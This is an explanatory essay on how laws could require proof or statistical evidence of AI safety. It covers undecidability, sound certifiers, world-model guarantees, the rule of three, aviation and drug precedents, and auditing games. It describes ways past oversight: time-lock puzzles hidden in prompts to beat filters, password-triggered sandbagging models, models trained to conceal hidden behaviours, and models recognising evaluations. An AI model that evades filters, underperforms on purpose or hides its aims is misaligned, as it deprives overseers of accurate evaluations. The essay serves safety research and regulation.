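A proof that an AI system is safe may no longer hold after developers update the system or let it rewrite its own code. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) shows that, for a broad class of self-modifying systems, no algorithm can always decide in advance whether a safety property will survive the next modification. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, this time applied to the property "stays safe after the next change". Gumbau Mezquita concludes that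 a safety certificate can carry over automatically only once a system has stopped changing what it computes. Adding a second AI as supervisor does not solve the problem, because a supervisor able to judge a fully general system would have to be just as general and would need its own supervisor.

The natural legal approach is to certify each version separately and let the certificate lapse when the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that each version needs a new certificate, but objects that no general method can produce one before the change, and that after the change the new version is already acting. A law can avoid this problem by forbidding any change that has not first been proven safe. Developers would have to give up some harmless improvements because they could not prove them safe, but no uncertified version would run.

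Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, but concedes that the question is decidable for a single fixed finite system, though deciding it may take impractically long. The single-system case matters more to a regulator, because the company that wants to control a power grid is asking for permission to run one controller on one set of machines.

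### A certifier can refuse what it cannot check

Rice's theorem and its relatives rule out procedures that give the right answer about every system. A law does not need such a procedure, because a certifier can answer either "safe" or "not shown to be safe". A certifier that always gave the second answer would never wrongly call a system safe, but it would be useless. Pérez-Acle lists useful examples already in service. The eBPF verifier admits an extension to an operating system's core only if it can prove the extension safe. With "proof-carrying code", each program comes with a proof of its safety, which the recipient's computer checks before running the program.

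Pérez-Acle states the general condition. Let *P* be the set of all safe programs and *O* the smaller set that the gatekeeper has a duty to admit. The gatekeeper needs a checkable set *A* such that *O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*, meaning that *A* contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and no unsafe ones. The gatekeeper can reject the safe programs outside *A* without breaking any duty.

The drawback is that some safe systems will be rejected. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens under a very crude rule, which admits a system only if it contains no forbidden operation. Among tiny systems with three possible states, the rule admitted 71.9% of the safe ones, but among those with five states it admitted only 47.3%. It never admitted an unsafe system. A better rule would reject fewer safe systems, but someone has to invent it and prove that it never admits an unsafe one.

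Hard cases may also be rare among systems that nobody designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test missed 30.2% of the longest unsafe programs, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. These rates describe random strings of instructions and cannot be applied to AI agents. Yao argues that worst cases deserve more weight with advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong aims will search for situations that its checkers missed. That is a good reason to distrust short tests, but a weaker objection to a sound certifier, which rejects any system it cannot prove safe, including one built to defeat it.

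Requiring proof of safety before deployment would normally block today's frontier models, because nobody has a sound procedure that could verify that one of them has a property as broad as never causing serious harm. Legislators might accept such a ban for AI that controls power grid switches, but not for an office assistant.

Narrower requirements would work better, and Pérez-Acle offers advice on wording them. Compliance is easiest to confirm when a requirement calls for the system to do something observable. "Publishes a signed record before acting" is one example, because once the record exists, nothing can undo it. A rule that a system must never do something needs another means of enforcement, such as a conservative list of permitted programs, a time limit, or software that blocks the act when the system attempts it.

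### Building systems so that a proof is possible

Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary programs, so Melo and colleagues want developers to stop training arbitrary models and trying to verify them afterwards. Developers would instead start from a finite set of components proven to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could build an unlimited number of systems this way, all with the same guarantee.

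These researchers care most about whether an agent halts. An agent that calls a language model in a loop may never finish, which may leave no final output to judge. A counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps removes this problem and makes its alignment decidable, although they acknowledge that the check could still take far too long.

Melo and colleagues therefore also propose a less demanding method: checking each output as the system produces it. A "judge" function examines the answer, and if the answer fails, the system returns a harmless stock answer instead. This method requires no proof about the network itself. They admit that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

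*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how filters that screen a language model's prompts or answers without access to its weights can fail. The main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which encrypts a message quickly but takes a set amount of computing to open. An attacker locks a harmful request inside the puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the apparently random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to open the puzzle and carry out the request, but a filter that uses much less computing time than the model cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. A filter as powerful as the model might be able to, but it would itself need to be aligned. A filter that screens answers can fail even if it uses more computing time than the model, if the harm is itself hard to recognise.

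These theorems rest on common assumptions in cryptography and show only that some models can defeat such filters. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their main proof are contrived, but note that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016 an attacker stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw, once seen as only theoretical, in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, because an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment.

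This conclusion is too broad if it includes controls that need not judge meaning. The email gate that Baum and colleagues proposed holds back any message to an unapproved recipient, regardless of the message's content. A legislature could reasonably require a proof that such a gate works, and the proof would not depend on the model behind the gate.

### World models and specifications

A more ambitious programme, "guaranteed safe AI", extends proof from a system's outputs to their effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety with quantitative guarantees. A guarantee of this kind has three parts:

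- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what people are unsure about.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a proven limit on the probability that it does not.

For a power grid, the world model would describe the generators, the lines and the possible levels of demand. The specification might be that no line ever carries more than its rated load. The verifier would have to prove that no command the AI system can issue would overload a line at any level of demand in the model. This proof would not require anyone to understand how the AI system chose its commands.

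Engineers already write specifications like this for aircraft controllers, robots and medical devices. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that writing them is much harder for systems with open-ended uses, such as a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could instead try to prove that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

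The world model is just as difficult. Critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues offer several answers, one of which is to build the uncertainty into the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a proof covering 1,000 steps, that minimum is 99.9% if *ε* is one in a million, but only about 37% if *ε* is one in a thousand. The calculation depends on a good estimate of *ε*, and nobody knows how to make one for human behaviour.

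Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would itself be evidence that accurate world models are possible. But people might not be able to inspect such a model. They doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable, and suggest proving safety for a range of things people might do. The wider the range, the fewer useful actions the system will be able to prove safe. Accurate prediction is also not enough to ensure safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of the research, lists errors in observation, memory, evaluation and control among the faults that can lead a system with a world model to make unsafe decisions.

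The best argument for using a world model is that every way of judging safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model requires writing them down. A regulator can then challenge an assumption before deployment instead of discovering it after an accident.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director. It originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would soon acquire many of the skills that the programme had planned to develop in specialised ones. Ammann, the current director, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the programme moved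 £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also judges that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely to come in time.

The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which could protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A good precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But these proofs cover conventional software, which AI may help to write, not the behaviour of an AI model. Work on the original idea continues elsewhere. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, proposes agents that learn world models that a verifier can analyse.

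### Cheaper proofs still need something to prove

Proofs about software used to take so much labour that engineers wrote them only for small, critical components. AI systems now write very large proofs in formal languages, and a small trusted program checks every step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the AI that wrote it. Ammann hopes that the same methods will extend verification to much larger systems. The worst-case theorems still hold, but a cautious certifier could approve systems more often if proofs took less labour.

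A checked proof establishes only the theorem as stated. In mathematics, that statement is often short and its terms have agreed definitions. "This system will not harm anyone" has no agreed formal version, and proving more theorems will not produce one. Suppose a company proves that its controller never overloads a power line. The controller may protect the line by cutting off a hospital, and if the specification does not mention the hospital, the proof is still valid when the hospital loses power. Agarwal believes that no complete formal definition of alignment is possible because human values cannot be fully written down. Even if that is right, a legislature can define particular acts that a system must not commit.

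If proofs became easy to produce, companies would also have a reason to choose specifications that are easy to satisfy. Lawmakers who required proof would have to decide who writes the specification and who checks the world model. Ammann expects that as proving scales up, people will have to focus their auditing on these specifications and assumptions. Regulators would also need a way to confirm that a proof applies to the system the company has deployed, which Ammann counts among the open problems.

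A system that hides misbehaviour could not get past a sound proof by acting well in tests, but it could still do harm in ways that the specification omits or the world model gets wrong. Such an omission or error might go unnoticed until the harm was done. Ammann therefore proposes continually comparing the world model with observations while the system runs. On a power grid, for example, the system could return control of the switches to a human operator if a line's measured load did not match the model's prediction.

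## How much testing a safety threshold needs, and what other industries do

A law can set a maximum failure rate instead of requiring proof of safety. For example, it might let a company deploy a model once tests had shown that serious failures occur in fewer than one in a million uses. Aviation regulators already set limits like this. The basic arithmetic is simple, but it is much harder for legislators to decide what the rate should measure and for testers to get results that carry over to real use.

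### What the number can measure

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish thresholds for computation, capability and risk. A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above which it classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model and report incidents, among other duties (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Compute is easy to measure and to forecast before training, but it is a poor guide to danger because better data and more efficient algorithms can make a model more capable without extra computation (*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to pick out models that need a closer look.

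A capability threshold is closer to the harm. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a simulated company network without knowing how many criminals will try it on a real one. But the danger also depends on who gets access to the model and how well their targets defend themselves. The wording of these thresholds also varies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared how three companies' policies treated cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depended on how much extra harm a model would cause and OpenAI's on what the model could do, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 set no cyber threshold. Thresholds for biological weapons often use the phrase "meaningful uplift", which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises as too vague to enforce consistently without numbers.

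British nuclear regulators use risk thresholds. They treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). When they do mention risk, they may leave out the probability. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), xAI scored 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance fully in numbers. Its policy referred to a "non-trivial risk" of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but gave no probability for "non-trivial".

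Companies have some excuse, because these probabilities are very hard to estimate. For each kind of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the total expected without AI. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, each success costs the victim $1 million, and a model raises the success rate from 2% to 3%, the model adds $100 million of harm a year. For real cyberattacks, the researchers had to rely on their own judgment for many of the inputs. Even their starting figure, the yearly cost of cybercrime without AI, could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

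Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, but warn that a limit on estimated risk gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

A limit on serious failures per use is a narrow kind of risk threshold that avoids some of this guesswork. The law defines which failures count as serious, and testers measure how often they happen.

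### Three million clean trials

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The probability that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers who see no failures want to know how high *p* could still be. By convention, they rule out any value that would have given such a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest value left satisfies

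(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Failures allowed at 100 million uses a day |
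|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 every ten days |

A company could tolerate a hundred wrong refunds a day, but a hundred sets of working instructions for a nerve agent would be a catastrophe, so the two kinds of failure need different limits.

The test often rejects models that meet the limit of one failure in a million uses. A model that fails once in two million uses, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, a model must fail no more than about once in 58 million uses. Testers can allow one failure if they run about 4.7 million trials, or two if they run about 6.3 million.

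Three million short conversations at a cent each cost $30,000, which is affordable, but three million long tasks for an AI agent at $100 each cost $300 million. Somebody also has to check every result. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Similarly, if the software that grades a model's answers catches only half of the serious failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*.

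In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similarly discouraging result by another route. They calculated that an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should expect a 50:50 chance of its running as long again before the first failure. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would need to have watched a billion already. A shorter test is enough only for someone who already had strong grounds for trusting the program.

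### Where the assumptions break down

The rule of three assumes that trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment, so the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A company can draw test cases at random from the logs of an existing chat service, but a new product has no logs, and people find new uses for a model once they have it. Because of evaluation awareness, a model may also treat an exact copy of a real request differently if something else reveals that it is a test.

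The rule also assumes that users come across failures by chance, whereas attackers look for them. A failure rate for ordinary users is therefore almost no help in estimating the risk from attackers. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The model has a 74% chance of passing a test of three million random prompts. But an attacker who uses software to send prompts continuously may eventually find one that works, and can then reuse it and post it online.

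Developers also change models after testing them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except by running the program for a long time without a failure. A strict law would make testers restart the count from zero after each update.

Engineers have tried to reduce some of this effort with "reliability growth" models, which use the times between past failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. These models work for modest reliability targets. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini describe, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the program's average time to failure at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Testers find the common faults first, so each later repair takes longer and achieves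 less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Finally, the trials may not be independent. If software generates three million prompts by filling in a thousand templates, and the model handles every version of a template in the same way, testers have in effect run only about a thousand trials. Their upper bound on the failure rate is then three in a thousand rather than one in a million. Failures in use can cluster as well. An average of 100 a day might mean a month with no failures followed by 3,000 in one afternoon, when an event in the news leads thousands of people to ask the same unusual question.

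A modest doubt about any of these assumptions can matter more than millions of extra trials. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example from aviation. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, as their safety analyses claim, while the other 10% are much worse and have one in every hundred flights. Someone who boards a new model without knowing which group it belongs to faces a risk of about one in a thousand:

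0.9 × 10<sup>−7</sup> + 0.1 × 10<sup>−2</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−3</sup>

Nearly all of that risk comes from the 10% chance that the analysis is wrong. Strigini proposes operating the system under strict monitoring and gaining confidence as it runs without incident. Until then, a second, more modest safety argument helps if it would still hold if the main one failed. Likewise, an official who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model's tests missed something important should ask the company about that possibility before asking for another ten million trials.

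### A statistical certificate for neural networks

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying AI systems against a numerical limit on failure. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, *δ*, and the range of inputs, *ε*, over which it applies. Levy and Perl compare this with a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for faster travel. The developer or an outside examiner then estimates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, without needing the model's weights, and the authority certifies the system if that bound is no higher than *δ*.

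The estimate comes from a method called RoMA, designed for networks that sort inputs into categories. It works like this:

1. Take an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and make many slightly altered copies.
2. Run the network on each copy and record its confidence in the most plausible wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, transforming them mathematically if they do not.
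4. Use the curve to calculate how often the wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many inputs in a category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

RoMA extrapolates from near misses, so it can estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample. This is its main advantage over counting failures, and also its main weakness, since nobody has observed the far end of the curve. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where researchers could calculate the exact answer, RoMA came within 1%. On a language model whose input contained random typing errors, it gave 94.44% where the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small, but it is more than a million times larger than a limit of one in a billion. The language model's scores also often failed the bell-curve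 check, so the method could not support a formal certificate.

Levy and Perl's case study is an emergency braking system that must recognise pedestrians. They set *δ* at one failure in a billion hours and divide this allowance among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, taking account of how often each occurs. They describe the study as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for a real braking system.

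They calculate their margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average can stray from the true one. Getting that margin down to one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> images, or 73 years of testing at a billion images a second. The limit is also per hour, while the method estimates failures per image, and a camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. For a limit such as one in a thousand, the same formula requires about 2.3 million images, which is feasible.

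The certificate does not cover attackers or inputs outside the agreed range, and Levy and Perl leave general-purpose models as an open problem. They acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so a system that misbehaves only in response to a rare cue could pass. Developers would have to repeat the test after every material update. The first stage would be useful even with a different test in the second, because it makes an authority state publicly, before anyone sees the results, how many failures it will accept.

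### Aircraft: limits that nobody can test

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* traces aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours of flying back to the 1970s, when there were about four accidents per million hours. Aircraft systems accounted for perhaps a tenth of these. To improve on that, regulators aimed for less than one such accident in ten million hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, they assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people, and gave each one a hundredth of the total. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just meets the limit for one critical system still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

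No one can confirm by testing that a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate that testers running one copy of such a system would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Reliability growth models did not help much either. For one experimental program, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken about 340,000 years.

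Aviation regulators therefore rely heavily on design rules. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the FAA, the American aviation regulator, tells designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however improbable the failure. The aircraft must still be able to keep flying and land safely. Designers achieve this by adding backups and isolating systems from one another, and the FAA warns that one such technique is seldom enough. For parts that wear out, engineers can also calculate failure probabilities that are too low to measure by testing. If each of two pumps has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing during a flight, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in ten billion.

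This calculation does not work for software, because identical copies have identical bugs. Even versions written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose two programs each fail once in a thousand runs. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million runs. If they share a tenth of their failures, they fail together once in 10,000 runs. Developers who use one language model to check another should expect a similar problem, since companies train their models on much the same text.

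Aviation relies on a software standard called DO-178, which sets out how developers must specify, write, review and test code. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from measurements of the development process because its drafters had no confidence in the results. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) criticises regulators for demanding a very low failure rate and then accepting other, insufficient evidence because nobody can demonstrate that rate.

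The record is nevertheless very good. Levy and Perl write that no airliner has crashed because software certified under this standard failed, though that depends on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software followed a bad specification that let it push the nose down based on data from a single faulty sensor.

The rule about single failures would suit AI best. For the regional power grid, it would mean assuming that the model will one day send the worst command it can, and requiring the rest of the system to keep power flowing to the hospitals anyway. The model's failure rate would then matter much less, and so would whether it is hiding something. The rule is much harder to apply to a chatbot, because nobody can list everything that people might do with its answers.

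Aviation has no established way yet to certify a language model. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, wants evidence that an AI system performs safely within a declared range of operation. Its first proposal covers systems that learn from data but leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace. For systems that cannot meet such strict limits, Littlewood and Strigini suggest openly setting a weaker requirement, at least at first, and treating it as a political decision about acceptable risk.

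### Drugs and cars

Drug regulators also approve products that trials cannot fully test. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be one in a thousand, and millions of people may later take it. Regulators can therefore require companies to keep studying a drug after approval. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes such a study of an inhaled painkiller. The researchers planned for 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, that would be enough to show that the rate was below 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases anyway, so they added comparison groups to see whether the drug made such problems more common.

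Monitoring a product in use can miss harms. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) explain in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that random errors in recording side effects usually make a real harm harder to see. Monitoring can also detect harm too late, as it did when thousands of children were born with severe defects after their mothers took thalidomide for morning sickness. American regulators responded by demanding much stronger evidence before approval. Monitoring works best when a product reaches people gradually and doctors can stop using it. Investigators would have much less time with an AI model that gained 100 million users in its first week.

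A good theory can reduce the amount of testing needed. American regulators mostly crash cars at 35 miles (56 kilometres) an hour and do not need to repeat the test at every lower speed, because a slower crash exerts less force on the car. Engineers can also design for more force than they expect, to leave some margin. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that neither approach works for ordinary software. Its failures come from particular combinations of events, and a program that handles a hard case may fail on an easy one.

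### Does testing need a causal theory?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue from these examples in *Beyond Benchmarks* that a regulator can learn about future performance from tests only if a causal theory connects the two, as Newton's laws do for crashes and pharmacology does for drugs. Deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, has no such theory. They imagine a regulator giving a talking toy six requests to see whether it refuses the dangerous ones, all of which happen to contain the word "help". A toy that had only learned to refuse requests containing "help" would get full marks, but it would still tell a child how to build a bomb if the child asked for "instructions". They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a test, however large, predicts how a model will behave.

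That goes too far, because random sampling requires no theory of how the product works. The toy passes because someone made up the six test requests. If testers drew thousands of requests at random from those that children really make, dangerous ones without the word "help" would turn up about as often as they do in use, and the rule of three would hold whatever shortcut the toy had learned. Perl co-wrote both *Beyond Benchmarks* and the certification proposal, which relies on sampling much more, though only within an agreed range of inputs.

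Stanovsky and colleagues' better objection to large benchmarks is that developers adjust their models until they pass. Fresh test cases reduce this problem but do not remove it. If a company tests 20 models whose failure rates are exactly at the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A law that relied on such tests would have to make companies report every attempt, including failed ones.

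For a fixed and fairly narrow use, a company can get a representative sample before deployment by running the model alongside its staff without letting it act. An insurer could feed every real claim to a model for three months, let employees make the decisions as usual, and count the model's serious mistakes. Showing that the model makes serious mistakes on fewer than one in 10,000 claims would take about 30,000 claims without one. An official could reasonably accept that result as long as the model and the mix of claims stayed the same and people had no way to learn which false claims the model accepts.

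A grid controller could run in the same way for a year without encountering the kind of storm that blacks out a region. To predict what it would do in such a storm, engineers need a theory that connects its behavior on calm days to its behavior in storms. For such cases, Stanovsky and colleagues are right that deep learning does not supply that theory. Wherever a malfunction would be grave, they would require a human operator to approve each of the AI's decisions, however well it did in tests. For uses such as games and spam filters, they would require only warning labels like those on cigarettes.

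The reliability of human approval depends on the operator's attention, and Stanovsky and colleagues worry that operators will become a "rubber stamp". Regulators can at least measure this by slipping known errors into the operator's queue and counting how many get through. A few hundred would be enough to expose an operator who approves nearly everything.

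## Experiments on finding hidden misbehaviour before release

A legislature could require every advanced model to pass an examination by outsiders, who would look for hidden aims or abilities. The reliability of a pass depends on how often the examiners catch a model that is hiding something. Researchers cannot measure that rate on ordinary models, because nobody knows which of them should fail. Instead, they run experiments called auditing games, in which they train some models to misbehave in a known way, give them to people who do not know what the training was, and count how many of the hidden behaviours those people find.

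### Planted secrets

Seth and Sankarapu report that in a blind game in 2025, teams with interpretability tools did much better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team without access to the data. This is encouraging, but the better teams had both the tools and the data, so the result does not show legislators which one examiners need.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less encouraging game, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A sandbagging model does worse on a test than it could. For example, it might score low on a test of whether it can break into a power company's network, and then be released to customers with fewer safeguards than it needs.

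A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, both versions of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which would show their full ability only if the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. A "blue team" of similar size then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It could question the models and inspect their internal activity, but it could not train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the sandbaggers.

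In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It got two out of five right, still slightly worse than random guessing.

Training did work very well for a different purpose, which was measuring what the models could do. After training on a single correct demonstration of a test's task, every sandbagger performed at its full ability, though demonstrations from other tests did not work. Some harmless models also improved, so the improvement did not reveal which models had been sandbagging. But an official who wants to know whether a model can attack a power company needs to know only how capable it is, not whether it was hiding the ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to developers as a short-term remedy. They warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their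 own.

The experiment used ten models, including those in a practice game, and one blue team, which is too few to calculate a reliable detection rate. Because the red team was trying to win, its models may have been harder to catch than one that developed misbehaviour by accident, though Taylor and colleagues also think a model that adapts to its examiners could be harder still.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) included many more audits because it used an AI agent as the auditor. The researchers trained 56 versions of the same Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of over 11,000 audits. It made ten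 guesses at the end of each audit, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

With only a chat window, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that looked inside the suspect model were less useful. One of them, which adjusted the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

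The results also varied greatly with how the models had learned their hidden behaviours. Some had learned from documents describing their own supposed behaviour, and the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time against the easier of these models. Others had learned from examples of the behaviour itself. The best tools lost most of their advantage against those that had also received the more effective training against confessing. A developer will not know in advance which group a real model resembles.

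Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger auditor might do better. In other ways the test was generous, because the agent had ten guesses and every model had a secret, so it never had to decide whether there was anything to find. The blue team in the sandbagging game failed mostly at making that decision. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes barely used the tool, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to draw a conclusion from it. Human examiners could easily have the same trouble, so a right of access is of little use unless they know how to use it.

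Auditors do better when a model does not hide its misbehaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent caught all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an examination could at least keep models with crude failures off the market.

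### Reading deception from a model's internal activity

While a model works on an answer, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results:

score = *c*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c*<sub>n</sub>*a*<sub>n</sub>

Here the *a*s are the model's internal activity and the *c*s are the probe's coefficients. Researchers collect honest and deceptive answers, and an algorithm chooses coefficients that give the deceptive ones higher scores. The researchers then pick a cut-off and treat any new answer that scores above it as suspect.

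In the best results that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 AUROC on realistic scenarios in which a model had something to conceal. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers when the cut-off was set so that 1% of honest answers caused a false alarm. Probes have also detected changes in reasoning models that were not visible in the output, such as a sharp drop, partway through the reasoning, in a model's inclination to refuse a request.

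Even a 1% false alarm rate can mean that most flags are wrong if deception is rare. Suppose an examiner collects 100,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe flags at least 95 of these, along with about 1,000 honest answers. Refusing a licence because of a single flag would therefore be a mistake. The examiner can still use the probe to choose which answers to investigate, since one confirmed lie about something serious may be enough to refuse a licence.

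In the sandbagging game, where somebody was trying to mislead the examiners, probes did better than reading the models' answers, but much less well than those figures would suggest. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests. They also raised false alarms on harmless models with odd habits, and the blue team found it hard to calibrate the scores and therefore to trust them. Probes also have to learn from existing examples of deception, but examiners are worried about a kind that nobody has seen yet.

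### Models that recognise the examination

The planted models showed little sign of knowing what the auditors were doing, but current frontier models often work it out. In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a summary of its pre-release testing, alongside a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent misbehaving were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation, according to a Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

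The 96% figure is easy to misread, because a model can consider that it is in a test without behaving differently. It may decide that it is not in a test, or decide that it is and still behave as it would anywhere else, which is what Anthropic asks of it.

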